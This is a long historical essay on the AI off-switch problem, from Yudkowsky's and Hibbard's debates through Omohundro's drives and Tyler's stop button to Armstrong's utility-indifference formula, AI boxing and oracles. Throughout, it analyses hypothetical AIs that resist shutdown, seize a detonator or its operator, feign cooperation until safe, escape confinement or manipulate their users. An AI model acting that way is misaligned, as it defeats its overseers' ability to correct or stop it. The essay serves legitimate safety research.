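Yudkowsky told Anand that he was "tentatively ready" to call the design "structurally inescapable", because the AI should be able to recognise anything he could imagine going wrong. This judgement depended on what he could imagine, and nobody could check it by calculation.

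Checking it would first require a probability distribution over utilities, which is a list of possible utility functions *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on, with a probability for each. The 2001 design instead assigns probabilities to descriptions of Friendliness. If an outcome has a 90% chance of fitting the description and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the outcome has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Yudkowsky thought a single probability for a whole description was too crude.

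The design also has no decision rule that turns these probabilities into a choice. An obvious candidate is to score each action A by

Σ P(*Uᵢ*) × (the expected value of *Uᵢ*, given A),

but then someone has to put the different utility functions on a common scale. Otherwise a function that uses larger numbers would dominate the sum for no good reason. Someone would also have to say how the probabilities change when a person objects or reaches for the switch. With all this in place, a theorem could state the conditions under which the AI never gains by blocking a correction. Yudkowsky offered no such theorem.

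In a 2004 essay, he recalled realising, at about twenty, that programmers might choose the wrong goals for an AI. His first reaction was that an AI maximising a fixed utility function wouldn't let anyone tamper with it, so he needed "a correctable utility function" that would stay correctable as the AI rewrote itself. He added that he hadn't used those words at the time. This is close to how researchers later posed the off-switch problem, but he was writing from memory, and the essay contains no such function.

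By June 2006, Yudkowsky had abandoned the design in *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote in an email, which Bill Hibbard quoted in a reply, that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except possibly a section where he had worked out the value of information, "but that's standard". The value of information is the idea that asking is worthwhile when the answer might change your choice, and it was the part of the design closest to ordinary decision theory.

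### Can human approval train an AI?

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had published a different plan in 2001, which was to give machines emotions instead of laws. Simple machines would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire what they had learned into more powerful machines as their source of reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward.

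In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence could hardly mistake a smiley face for a person. On 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky answered that nobody gives the AI its code to check against what the programmers meant, because "the AI *is* the code". He argued that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, it would value a galaxy full of them far more than avoiding a programmer's frown.

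Hibbard had already changed the plan in 2004. One learning process would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when those people agreed with it. A second would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded for their happiness. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since the AI could build tiny molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" In his reply of 15 June, Hibbard called the scenario inconsistent because it assumed a system clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to recognise a human. He argued that people broadly agree about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if it were rewarded for doing so. His public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network and of caring more about drama than truth.

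Hibbard was right that a very capable AI could learn what people mean by "human", but Yudkowsky had distinguished the ability to tell two things apart from sorting them as people want. Suppose the training examples are three smiles, marked as good, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. These examples fit both a rule that rewards only human smiles and one that also rewards smiley faces. A cleverer machine could easily tell a human smile from a smiley face, but the examples don't determine which rule its reward follows.

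In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different problem, writing that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face claim mistaken, but called it moot. For the general problem, he cited a 2005 book by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Yudkowsky had illustrated the same failure in 2001 with his second scene, in which the AI plans to rewire its programmer's brain, but Hibbard's note doesn't mention that scene.

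This failure matters for off switches because pressing one also expresses human disapproval, so an AI trained on approval has a reason to change the people who control the switch.

The exchange also shows how forum arguments could be left out of published work. Yudkowsky explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, mostly in conversation or by email. He singled out Hibbard because his editors wanted him to quote specific people and Hibbard had published in a peer-reviewed journal. He would have preferred to criticise Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, since only Hutter's proposal was rigorous enough that its author couldn't dodge an objection by promising a different algorithm, but the model would have taken too long to explain. Yudkowsky's own 2001 design was open to the same complaint.

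### A judge who can only say yes or no

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would act where the estimated wishes agreed. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense Fred wants box B.

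This is the ambitious version of the motivational approach, but the essay also includes human checks. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the young AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or carry out a controlled shutdown. It should also shut down in an orderly way if it finds that people, on reflection, wouldn't want it to run. Yudkowsky thought this made the option of shutting down part of the AI's goal.

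He also considered an outside check, in case the AI worked as designed but harmed people. The programmers could appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. He wrote that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," meaning that the programmers could also stop the project themselves but could not adjust a running AI to get the future they preferred.

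This rule exists because repeated vetoes can become a way to steer the future. Programmers who can reject one design and try another get log₂ *n* bits of influence by choosing among *n* designs. Yudkowsky would allow three tries, or about 1.6 bits, but he warned against sixteen, which would give them 4 bits.

Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that horrifies people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. A Last Judge who rejected everything horrifying would therefore reject good outcomes too. He doubted that he could answer ten such moral questions correctly himself, and said only that a Last Judge would be difficult to set up safely. One difficulty, suggested by his AI-box argument, is that the judge would have to rely on what the AI shows them.

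The off switch in this essay is also temporary. Yudkowsky thought the programmers must eventually make a last decision and set the AI "irrevocably in motion". They can always refuse before then, but they have no special role afterwards. He says little about how to stop the AI from influencing that decision.

### The two texts of 2008

Yudkowsky's criticism of Hibbard appeared in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in a volume that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. The chapter gave academic authors a version of the forum arguments that they could easily cite. In one example, a programmer builds an AI to bring about communism because he expects communism to make people happy. He may be wrong, so he should give the AI the value itself, people's happiness, and let it revise the prediction. The example repeats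 part of the lesson of 2001, that a machine should not treat its makers' guesses as final, without using the two semantics.

The off-switch argument is much easier to find in the other text, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro posted the paper online in November 2007, and it appeared in a conference volume the following February. He gave a ten-minute version in Memphis on 3 March 2008. An earlier speaker had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. In a revised transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro replied that even a chess robot would resist being unplugged.

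His argument applies to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. It is the coffee argument with chess in place of coffee. A robot that values only chess can't play once someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this logic, while very smart people kept arguing against it. He had expected them to start designing safe systems instead.

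Goal preservation follows in a similar way. If someone persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, its future actions will destroy what it now values. It therefore has a reason to protect its utility function, just as Yudkowsky's AI has a reason to protect G3. Omohundro listed three exceptions:

- a utility function that directly rewards changes to itself
- one that takes up so much storage that deleting unused parts pays off
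- a conflict in which an agent adds a taste for revenge so that others will fear to harm it

In 2001, Yudkowsky noted that an AI might change its goals if people threatened to destroy it for refusing, though it would do better to cheat if it could get away with it.

An AI with external reference semantics can keep the same aim, Friendliness, while it revises its description of that aim. But it will still resist anyone who tries to replace the aim itself, and it may resist a correction it doesn't believe.

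Omohundro also explained why he expected advanced systems to have utility functions. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources. A self-improving system would find and remove such faults, and in the limit it would behave as if it maximised expected utility. He thought barriers would do little to stop this, because the system would treat them as problems to solve. If its makers gave it a revulsion at changing its own code, it might build other agents to do the work.

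Omohundro's claim covers only sufficiently advanced systems. An ordinary chess program can't represent anything outside the board, so it can't reason about its plug. He also limited the claim by defining drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) assessed the drives as one of five predictions. A forum post on the same case, *AI prediction case study 5*, notes that many people show no strong desire to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense. He would therefore have to assume either that AIs will differ from these people or that greater intelligence would give them the drives too, and the post finds no real evidence for this in his paper.

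The objection is stronger against the drive to self-improvement than against the chess robot example, which needs only a goal, some foresight and a way to interfere with the plug. The word "unless" in the definition allows for a chess robot that lets people turn it off, but the Memphis talk doesn't describe a utility function that would produce one.

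## 2009–2010: stop buttons on blogs and the first formula for indifference

Tim Tyler, who made short videos about the future of machines, thought engineers could build a superintelligent agent that didn't object when people switched it off. He explained how in *Stopping Superintelligence*, an undated essay written as a video script, with gaps for footage of Omohundro speaking. Its greeting and sign-off match those of scripts Tyler posted in July and August 2009, such as *Ultimate Encephalization Quotient* (2009), so he probably wrote it around then. That would be about a year before the first formula for an indifferent AI, though the order isn't certain.

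Tyler's example is a gold-mining machine that reduces the planet to rubble in its search for gold atoms. Like the coffee robot, it resists anyone who tries to switch it off. One way to prevent this is to give the machine human values from the start, but Tyler expected less careful teams to finish first. Another is to let people keep updating its goals, as Asimov's robots take new orders, but a superintelligent agent would naturally resist the updates.

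Tyler therefore chose a smaller problem, how to design a machine that suspends its activities at a set time or when someone asks. He argued that people who can stop a misbehaving machine can probably reprogram and restart it, which gives them a crude way to change its goals. He treated this modest version of the motivational approach as a design requirement that engineers could write into the utility function.

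### Making "off" as good as "on"

Omohundro had discussed machines of this kind in a talk on AI and human morality, along with an objection he credited to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. A machine that is supposed to switch itself off can never be quite sure that the right moment has come. If a mistaken shutdown would be a disaster by its own standards, a small doubt is enough to keep it running. Suppose the machine is 99.9% sure, and a mistaken shutdown would reduce its utility by a million units. The expected loss from shutting down is then 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units, so the machine stays on unless a correct shutdown is worth more than about that much.

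Tyler called this analysis sloppy because it takes the million units as given. He wrote that the utility of being off is "one of the parameters under control of the designers", who can keep it "dynamically equal to the expected utility of being switched on". This makes *u* and *s* equal in the coffee robot's inequality, so the machine loses no utility even when the shutdown is a mistake.

But valuing both states equally solves only half of the problem Tyler chose. A machine designed this way has no reason to resist a person switching it off, but it also has no reason to switch itself off at midnight. For a timed shutdown, it must value being off after midnight more than being on. Tyler relied on this second design when he defended the essay in a LessWrong discussion, where he described a machine that rates a failure to stop very negatively. Such a machine has a reason to stop at the deadline,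 but if people decide to let it run for another day, it also has a reason to prevent them.

### What has to stop

Much of the essay concerns a different difficulty, how to specify what the machine must switch off. A powerful agent may build other machines and hire people to work for it. If it shuts itself down, its owners could face "an army of its minions" still digging for gold. The agent might even spread its work around on purpose, to protect it against an attack on its headquarters.

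The word "off" also needs a definition. Designers might require the machine to take no positive action after a certain date. The surest way for it to comply is to destroy itself, and Tyler imagined it doing so with a nuclear bomb.

A machine that knows its shutdown date raises a further dilemma. If it cares what happens after that date, it has a reason to arrange the future beforehand, for instance by leaving minions behind. If it doesn't care, it will push its problems past the date. For example, an agent that values nothing after 2100 won't worry about waste that starts to leak in 2101. Tyler compared this postponement with a theory of ageing in which natural selection delays the effects of harmful genes until late in life, when they do less damage to reproduction.

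He suggested several remedies:

- a quiet period before shutdown, during which the machine earns utility only by not doing its former work
- a definition of the machine that includes its minions, as a body includes its tissues, so that they stop too
- a duty to keep track of subcontractors and tell them to stop
- regular shutdowns for inspection

He thought that with these in place, many worries about runaway machines would be fairly easy to avoid, though he admitted that people would be reluctant to turn off something so useful.

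LessWrong users debated this optimism. Tyler found it incredible that some of the smartest people on the planet would build a machine intelligence and leave off the big red stop button. He asked how hard it could be to tell a machine to count to 1,000 and then stop. One reply described how a machine could lose its safeguards without planning to escape. If a monitoring module slows the machine's planning, and the machine has a general rule that slowness is bad, it may find a shortcut around the module. Nothing in its reasoning would look like an attempt to avoid control.

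Another commenter asked how far the definition of a minion extends. It might have to include every piece of code the machine has written, or the ideas it has planted in people's minds. The commenter added that a machine expecting to become quiet later could first erase its knowledge of its minions. Tyler answered that a machine that wants to stop wouldn't do this, because it would count the result as a failure to stop. His answer is sound if the machine has the right concept of stopping, but it doesn't explain how to give the machine that concept, which was the commenter's question.

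Another objection was that anyone able to install a reliable kill switch could instead give the machine good goals, which would make the switch unnecessary. A defender of simple instructions replied that a machine might well understand "shut down now" and "translate this document into Russian" without being able to act sensibly on "bring about world peace". I think Tyler's side had the better argument, because an instruction to stop requires much less knowledge of human values than an instruction to make the world better. But Tyler's own list shows that stopping is less simple than he claimed, since a machine with enough influence has to stop many things besides itself.

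### A finger on the detonator

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a formula for the equality that Tyler had described in words. He put one version on LessWrong and a more exact one in a five-page technical report, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Both start with a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. The AI knows this, so it will try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wrote that this would be only "a slight extra difficulty" for a very intelligent AI.

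He wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, while leaving the rest of its goals unchanged. The detonator restrains the AI, and indifference changes its motivations so that it has no reason to dismantle the detonator.

The LessWrong post illustrates this with a toy case. The AI can cooperate, in which case business continues as usual. It can also turn against people, either ignoring the observer or taking control of the observer first. Taking control of the observer makes the plan more complicated, so it has a 2% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the explosives, compared with 1% for the simpler plan. If the AI ignores the observer when it turns against people, the observer presses the button, which destroys the AI with probability *p*.

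| The AI's choice | AI takes over | Explosives destroy it | It fails for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect and ignore the observer | 0.99 × (1 − *p*) | 0.99 × *p* | 0.01 |
| Defect and control the observer | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |

Suppose a takeover is worth 1 to the AI, both kinds of failure are worth 0, and *p* is 0.99. Ignoring the observer then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, and controlling the observer has one of 0.98. So if the AI defects, it will take control of the observer.

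If destruction by the explosives is also worth 1 and the other numbers stay the same, ignoring the observer scores 0.99, which beats 0.98, so the AI leaves the detonator alone. If it defects, the chance that it takes over falls from 98% to about 1%. A reader asked how being blown up could be worth as much as being in control. Armstrong replied that utilities don't "descend from on high", so the two are worth the same if the designers say so.

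The extra 1% risk of failure is essential because indifference only removes the benefit of interfering. The risk, which corresponds to *c* in the coffee robot example, gives the AI a reason not to interfere. If controlling the observer made the AI's plan simpler for some other reason, the AI would still do it.

Indifference also removes the explosives as a deterrent. Suppose the AI values business as usual at 0.985. Without indifference, it prefers cooperating to the best available takeover, which scores 0.98. With indifference, defecting scores 0.99, so it defects. One commenter worked out that the AI will always defect unless cooperation is worth more than 99% of a takeover. A later LessWrong thread, *utility indifference 2010 by fhi researcher*, contains a suggestion to fix this by adding a second set of explosives to which the AI isn't indifferent. The AI would have a reason to fear and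 disarm the second set, but no reason to touch the first.

### Deriving the formula

In the toy case, the designers can type in the value of an explosion. In practice, they wouldn't know how much a takeover is worth to the AI. Armstrong pointed out that if they did, they would set that value to zero or minus infinity and wouldn't need the detonator. The formula therefore has to work for a utility function that nobody fully understands.

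Armstrong's solution was to put a random event, *X*, between the button and the explosives. *X* could be a quantum measurement that gives 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, with the explosives going off only if the result is 1. Designers can make *p* as close to 1 as they like, but they must leave some chance that nothing explodes, because the method compares the AI's utility in worlds where the explosives fail with its utility in worlds where they work.

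*E* is the set of all possible worlds that share the same history up to *X*. It splits into *E*₁, where *X* = 1, and *E*₀, where *X* = 0. The AI's original utility function is now written *u*, and *U*(*E*₁) is the average of *u* over the worlds in *E*₁, weighted by their probabilities. *U*(*E*₀) is the same average for *E*₀.

We want the two averages to match, and we want to disturb the AI's other preferences as little as possible. So we add the same number *k* to every world in *E*₁. This raises their average by *k*, and the averages match when

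*U*(*E*₁) + *k* = *U*(*E*₀), which gives *k* = *U*(*E*₀) − *U*(*E*₁).

The new utility function, *v*, is therefore

*v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀)

for worlds in *E*₁, and *v* = *u* everywhere else.

For example, suppose that the explosion can lead to two equally likely worlds, worth 0 and 4, and that the worlds without it are worth 10. The explosion worlds average 2, so *k* is 8, and adding it raises their values to 8 and 12. The average is now 10 with or without the explosion, so the AI is indifferent to it. The two explosion worlds still differ by 4, so the AI still cares which of them it gets. If the designers had given both worlds a value of 10, the AI would also be indifferent to the explosion, but it would stop caring about anything that happened afterwards.

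The AI's expected utility for the whole group is now

(1 − *p*) × *U*(*E*₀) + *p* × *U*(*E*₀) = *U*(*E*₀),

and *p* has dropped out. Armstrong proved that, until *X* happens, the AI will make the same decisions whatever the value of *p*. It has nothing to gain by making the detonator less reliable, and nothing to gain by making it more reliable.

### Why the worlds need a shared history

Armstrong's first, simpler idea was to average all the worlds where *X* = 1, average all the worlds where *X* = 0, and use the difference as a single correction. Bostrom pointed out that the AI could lose its indifference by learning something new, as an example from the comment thread shows.

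Suppose the AI might have a backup copy and the four possible worlds are equally likely. The AI assigns a value of 0 to the world where the explosives destroy it and no backup survives, and a value of 2 to each of the other three.

| World | Original value | With one correction for all worlds | With a correction for each history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explosion, backup | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No explosion, no backup | 2 | 2 | 2 |
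| Explosion, backup | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Explosion, no backup | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The original averages are 2 without an explosion and 1 with one, so the single correction adds 1 to both explosion worlds. Their average is then 2, and the AI is indifferent as long as it doesn't know whether it has a backup. If it learns that it has none, an explosion is worth 1 and no explosion is worth 2, so it has a reason to disarm the explosives. If it learns that it has one, an explosion is worth 3 and no explosion is still worth 2, so it has a reason to set them off.

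Separate corrections for each history avoid this. The AI either had a backup before *X* or it didn't, so those worlds belong to different groups. The worlds with a backup need no correction, and the explosion without one needs a correction of 2. The AI is now indifferent whatever it learns about backups. The same grouping explains Armstrong's proof. Two worlds with the same history look the same until *X* happens, so a discovery before then rules out the whole group or none of it. The averages within the group therefore stay equal.

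Armstrong showed that an AI that can't yet tell some groups of histories apart can treat them as one group, calculate a joint correction and refine it later. In the backup example, the joint correction of 1 is a correct summary for an AI that doesn't know whether it has a backup, but it is a mistake to keep using it once the AI finds out. People can also use this result as a check, because even a crude version of the AI's utility function that they can understand should have equal averages on the two sides of *X*.

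The quantum event also has a practical use, since the AI can't predict it. If the AI could work out beforehand that *X* was certain to be 1, the group *E*₀ would contain only impossible worlds, so its average would be zero divided by zero and the program might fail. Armstrong thought a coin toss in a chaotic environment might also be unpredictable enough.

### Acting as if the explosives are duds

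Readers of the LessWrong post examined the formula much as academic reviewers would. One proposed a method that seemed simpler, changing the AI's beliefs instead of its utilities. The designers would give every world with *X* = 1 a probability of zero and scale up the other probabilities so that they summed to 1. An AI built this way would be certain that the explosives will fail. Its expected utility for the group *E* would be *U*(*E*₀), the same as under Armstrong's formula, so it would make the same choices before *X*.

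Armstrong agreed about the behaviour but disliked the method. A superintelligent AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. He also thought that surviving an event it considered impossible was "probably not a healthy thing for an AI". By contrast, an AI with adjusted utilities knows that the explosives will probably work but acts as if they won't.

In a later discussion, a critic asked for a single case in which the two methods lead to different behaviour, since otherwise one could hardly be safe and the other dangerous. The reply conceded that they might be equivalent, and said only that changing utilities automatically keeps related probabilities consistent. But the methods do differ after *X*. In the example with 8 and 12, the AI with adjusted utilities can learn that *X* = 1 and still prefer the better world, while the AI that gave *X* = 1 a probability of zero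 has no rule for what to believe next. This doesn't matter if the explosives have just destroyed the AI, but it does if designers use indifference for milder events. Armstrong later wrote in *The germ of an idea* that indifference is often equivalent to incorrect beliefs "but less fragile than that".

The comparison with false beliefs also exposed a more serious weakness. The same commenter pointed out that an AI certain the explosives will fail would still avoid alarming the observer, who might telephone the power plant or press a button the AI doesn't know about. The AI would keep appearing cooperative until it could survive anything else people might try.

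In the toy case, suppose an alarmed observer has a 5% chance of stopping the AI by some other means. Ignoring the observer now scores 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, while controlling the observer still scores 0.98. The AI goes back to controlling the observer, so the detonator no longer works as a safeguard.

Armstrong offered a modest defence, replying that the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which could give people time to react. He added that the explosives were not an ideal example and that he was more interested in applying indifference to an AI that answers questions. The commenter accepted that the idea was potentially useful. In the later thread, *utility indifference 2010 by fhi researcher*, a defender of the method described the detonator as "an inert lump" from the AI's point of view. The defender argued that the AI would go after nuclear missiles or the president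 first, so the person in the shed with the explosives might have time to act. This argument depends on the takeover being slow enough to notice and assumes that the AI's other plans don't happen to involve the shed.

### The lottery objection

Another commenter thought indifference would make an AI behave absurdly. Suppose the commenter is indifferent to dying tomorrow and can play a lottery with a 1% chance of winning 99 units of utility and a 99% chance of losing 1. The lottery's expected value is zero, since 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. Now suppose the commenter arranges to die after losing, and so survives only by winning 99. If indifference makes death worth as much as survival, death is worth 99 too, so the lottery is worth 99 whether the commenter wins or loses.

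Armstrong first answered that dying after a loss has the same utility as surviving after a loss, so dying doesn't help. The commenter wasn't persuaded and restated the objection in the post's terms. In this version, the commenter builds an agent that plays the lottery at 11 p.m. and tries to kill the commenter if the ticket loses, while the commenter avoids looking at anything. The post had grouped worlds by what the AI can observe before the event. Since the commenter observes nothing, winning and losing worlds fall into the same group, and nearly all the worlds in which nobody tries to kill the commenter are winning ones. The formula then raises the average utility of the other worlds to 99.

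This version does expose a gap in the post. Armstrong closed it by pointing to the report, which groups worlds by their actual history. The lottery agent can only set off the detonator, and by then the ticket has already lost. The explosives may work or fail, but both outcomes follow a losing ticket, so both are worth −1. In the winning worlds the detonator never operates, and the formula doesn't change their values. The plan is therefore worth 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0, the same as not playing.

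The commenter conceded and said that the definition based on observations had caused part of the confusion. Armstrong replied that he had forgotten why he had put certain things in the formalism, and now remembered. The objection had shown that a group must depend on what has happened in the world, and that an AI must not be able to merge two groups by choosing not to observe.

In the same exchange, Armstrong noted that an indifferent AI gives full weight to a reward promised if *X* = 0, even though *X* will probably be 1, and no weight to a reward promised if *X* = 1. Suppose *p* is 0.99 and someone offers the AI 10 units if the explosives fail. The offer has an expected value of 0.1 units, but the AI would give up 9 units to get it. Armstrong mentioned this as evidence that indifference is hard to break. By 2015, researchers considered such bets a problem in their own right.

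### Can anyone edit the utility function?

RolfAndreassen, another commenter, questioned whether there would be anything to apply the formula to. If programmers could calculate the utility of each outcome in a separate piece of code, they could list their own possible actions and choose the best one, without needing an AI that acts for itself. If they do need such an AI, its utility calculation is probably spread over a huge number of inputs and internal steps, and no programmer can attach a correction to it. A similar complaint in the thread was that a filter is unnecessary if people know the utility function and impossible to apply if they don't.

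Armstrong answered the dilemma by arguing that people may know what a utility function is without knowing whether its results will be good, because they can't foresee all the outcomes or even say exactly what they want. They need access to the function to apply the formula, but they don't have to understand it. This is a good answer when the AI has an explicit utility function. For example, a chess program's rule for scoring positions may be only a few lines long, yet its programmers can't predict its moves.

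It doesn't address RolfAndreassen's point about AIs that have no such function. A commenter who agreed added that concepts such as "humans" and "taking control" would make a realistic utility function about as complex as a human brain, and preferred to raise AIs in a simulated world where they would think they were human. Armstrong replied that such concepts appeared only in the opening example, and that the formula requires only the event *X* and the AI's own numbers.

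The formula also requires someone to sort possible worlds by their history, and Armstrong admitted that people are unlikely to manage this. The AI would be much better at it, but he thought giving it the job could be dangerous. The concern still applies, because developers now produce language models by training, and no part of a trained model is known to be a utility function that they could inspect and correct.

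### Is indifference easy?

One commenter thought all this machinery was unnecessary. The commenter suggested that designers set the expected utility of stopping equal to the expected utility of carrying on, and update the first number whenever the second changes. The agent should also be lazy, so that it wouldn't interfere with the switch for no reason. Tyler's essay gives the same solution in nearly the same words.

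Armstrong objected that if an agent's utility function changes with every new piece of information, someone who controls the information can make it trade in circles at a loss, like Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. A self-improving AI would remove this flaw, which would also remove its indifference. The commenter replied that a woman may want different things before and after she becomes pregnant, even though her utility function stays the same and only her circumstances change. Armstrong answered that the proper comparison was with someone who could make her pregnant and not pregnant again at will, and trade toys with her each time.

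Armstrong and the commenter eventually discovered that they were using one word for two things. The commenter meant a fixed utility function with a clause saying that being stopped is worth as much as not being stopped. As the agent learned more, only the number produced by that clause would change. Armstrong apologised for the confusion but still held that such a clause has to be written "in a cunning way", or extra information will destroy the indifference.

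I think both were right. A fixed function can work, since *v* gives each possible world one unchanging value. But the clause is ambiguous unless it specifies which worlds to compare. The single correction in the backup example also makes stopping worth as much as carrying on, but it fails as soon as the AI checks for a backup. Tyler had asked for equality "at all times", and grouping worlds by their history makes that possible.

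### What an indifferent AI neglects

Some critics accepted that the formula works but questioned how the AI would behave as a result. In *utility indifference 2010 by fhi researcher*, one reader suggested that an AI in difficulty would taunt people into blowing it up, since it would value destruction as highly as success. This argument has the same flaw as the lottery plan. An AI that is failing at its task values an explosion only as much as carrying on and failing.

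A more damaging objection in the thread was that an AI which acts as if the explosives are duds won't prepare for an explosion. It might start flying aircraft or operating nuclear plants even when it knew that people were about to destroy it. The only answer was that an untidy shutdown is better than a takeover. That is true of a last resort, but the risk of an untidy shutdown would make people hesitate to press the button, and more so as the AI took on more important work.

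Commenters also returned to the problem of Tyler's minions. One reader thought it would be hard to get the AI to extend the mechanism to its successors. The reply was that an AI indifferent to the explosives has no reason to build successors that care about them. But it also has no reason to put explosives next to its successors. Another reader predicted that the AI would upload itself to the internet for the computing power there and escape the explosives as a side effect.

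In the LessWrong post, Armstrong was fairly confident that indifference would survive when the AI rewrote itself. The formula produces an ordinary utility function, so a self-improving AI has no inconsistency to remove. Applying the formula a second time changes nothing, because the averages already match. He was more cautious in the report. He expected an indifferent AI to choose indifferent replacements for its utility function unless it had some outside reason not to, such as another agent that had sworn to blow up indifferent AIs. But he warned that this was "not automatically true". The AI might, for example, raise the value of defecting in worlds where *X* never happens, which the formula doesn't affect.

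### How the formula reached later work

LessWrong Wiki's *Utility indifference* credits Armstrong with mathematical models of the idea, which it defines as the principle that, in any situation, the explosives going off should have the same utility as their not going off. The person who started the later thread wrote that they had "just noticed" that LessWrong had never linked to the report, but Armstrong had already linked to it while answering the lottery objection.

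In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) cites the report as the source of an idea that he adapts for agents that acquire their values over time and might manipulate the process. The report only partly acknowledges its own sources. It cites Omohundro's paper on AI drives, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and a forthcoming paper on oracle AI that Armstrong was writing with Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, but it doesn't mention Tyler or the LessWrong discussion. It groups worlds by their history without giving an example of what goes wrong otherwise, and only the LessWrong post records that Bostrom found the flaw.

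## 2010–2013: question-answering AI, tool AI and low-impact AI

Between 2010 and 2013, Armstrong and several others proposed systems that would be safer because they did less than an ordinary agent. Such a system might run in a simulation, answer questions, display plans, or carry out one task without disturbing anything else.

### The box reaches philosophy

In October 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers described a "leakproof singularity" at the Singularity Summit in New York. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, lists his four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (ways out of the simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*), give the AI no external input, and go slow.

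When Chalmers published the argument in 2010, he admitted that a leakproof simulation is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful only if it affects people, and even watching it lets information out. Its makers will also be able to give it more access, and it could try to persuade them by describing the diseases it would cure outside. Stopping it from talking to them wouldn't solve this, because an AI that has read human texts can predict how observers will react to what it does in the simulation. Chalmers therefore wanted to keep information about people from leaking in, though he thought a superintelligent AI might still learn about its designers from quirks in its world.

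Fabulich had made the central point in 2000 with his space heater example, but the documented link is to Yudkowsky, whose AI-box experiments Chalmers cited. Chalmers still recommended simulations for early systems, since they give people time to study an AI before it is clever enough to get out. He also raised a moral problem that the mailing lists had largely ignored: if the simulated systems are conscious, switching off their world could amount to genocide. He suggested slowing it down instead. In *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators*, Chalmers thanked those who wrote the 26 contributions to a symposium on his article.

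Forum users were still trying to improve the box. *AI in a box* (Arepo, 2011) proposed letting the AI out only if every gatekeeper agreed, and choosing gatekeepers with opposed beliefs, such as a religious believer, an atheist, an AI optimist and an AI pessimist. If nine gatekeepers each had an independent 50% chance of giving in, the AI would get out about 0.2% of the time. The chances would not be independent, though, if one argument worked on everyone. An off switch needs the opposite rule, where any one gatekeeper can press it, so that the AI has to persuade all nine to leave it on.

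### What the oracle paper concluded

LessWrong's wiki page *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name "oracle AI". In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a journal paper on the idea, *Thinking Inside the Box*. It drew on earlier discussion of confining an AI to a box, the danger that an oracle will persuade its keepers to release it, and Armstrong's utility indifference. It also discussed which questions are safe to ask and how to measure an oracle's accuracy. Later authors could cite the paper for all of this instead of a mailing-list archive.

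The paper recommended physical barriers in every case, though not as the only safeguard. It described controlling the oracle's motivation as promising, but said researchers would first have to understand AI motivation much better. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act in the world but would still be potentially dangerous.

The main objection to oracles is that answering questions is also a goal. Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make it more predictable. An oracle that values correct answers can also expect to give more of them if it stays on, so it has the same reason as the coffee robot to protect its off switch.

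### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong suggested in *The germ of an idea* that indifference could stop an oracle from manipulating people through its answers. Here, the random event in his formula determines whether anyone reads the answer, so the oracle chooses its answer as if nobody will.

Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price and loses one point for every unit of error. The price will be 100 if nobody reads the forecast. A published forecast of 100 makes a few people sell, while a published forecast of 40 causes a panic.

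| Forecast | Price if people read it | Error if people read it | Price if nobody reads it | Error if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60 |

If the oracle expects people to read its answer, it does better by forecasting 40 and causing the crash. It forecasts 100 if it acts as though nobody will read the answer.

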